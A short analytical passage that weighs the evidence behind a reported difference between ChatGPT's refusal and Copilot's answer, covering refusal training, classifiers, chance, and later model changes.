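The evidence that refusal training or a classifier explains ChatGPT's refusal is weaker. Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so the different answers could plausibly come from the surrounding products, but the outlets didn't identify the exact model behind either answer. Neowin also didn't print ChatGPT's refusal, so readers can't check whether it looked like a fixed block message or something the model had written.

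The difference may be due to chance, because Neowin did not say how many attempts it made. It also tested ChatGPT after Copilot had begun refusing, so OpenAI could have made its own change that week in response to the coverage. Asking both assistants the same question repeatedly on 25 February, with search on and off, would have resolved much of this uncertainty. Repeating the comparison now would not resolve it, because both companies have since changed their models. Only Microsoft and OpenAI could still investigate the original difference, provided they kept the records.
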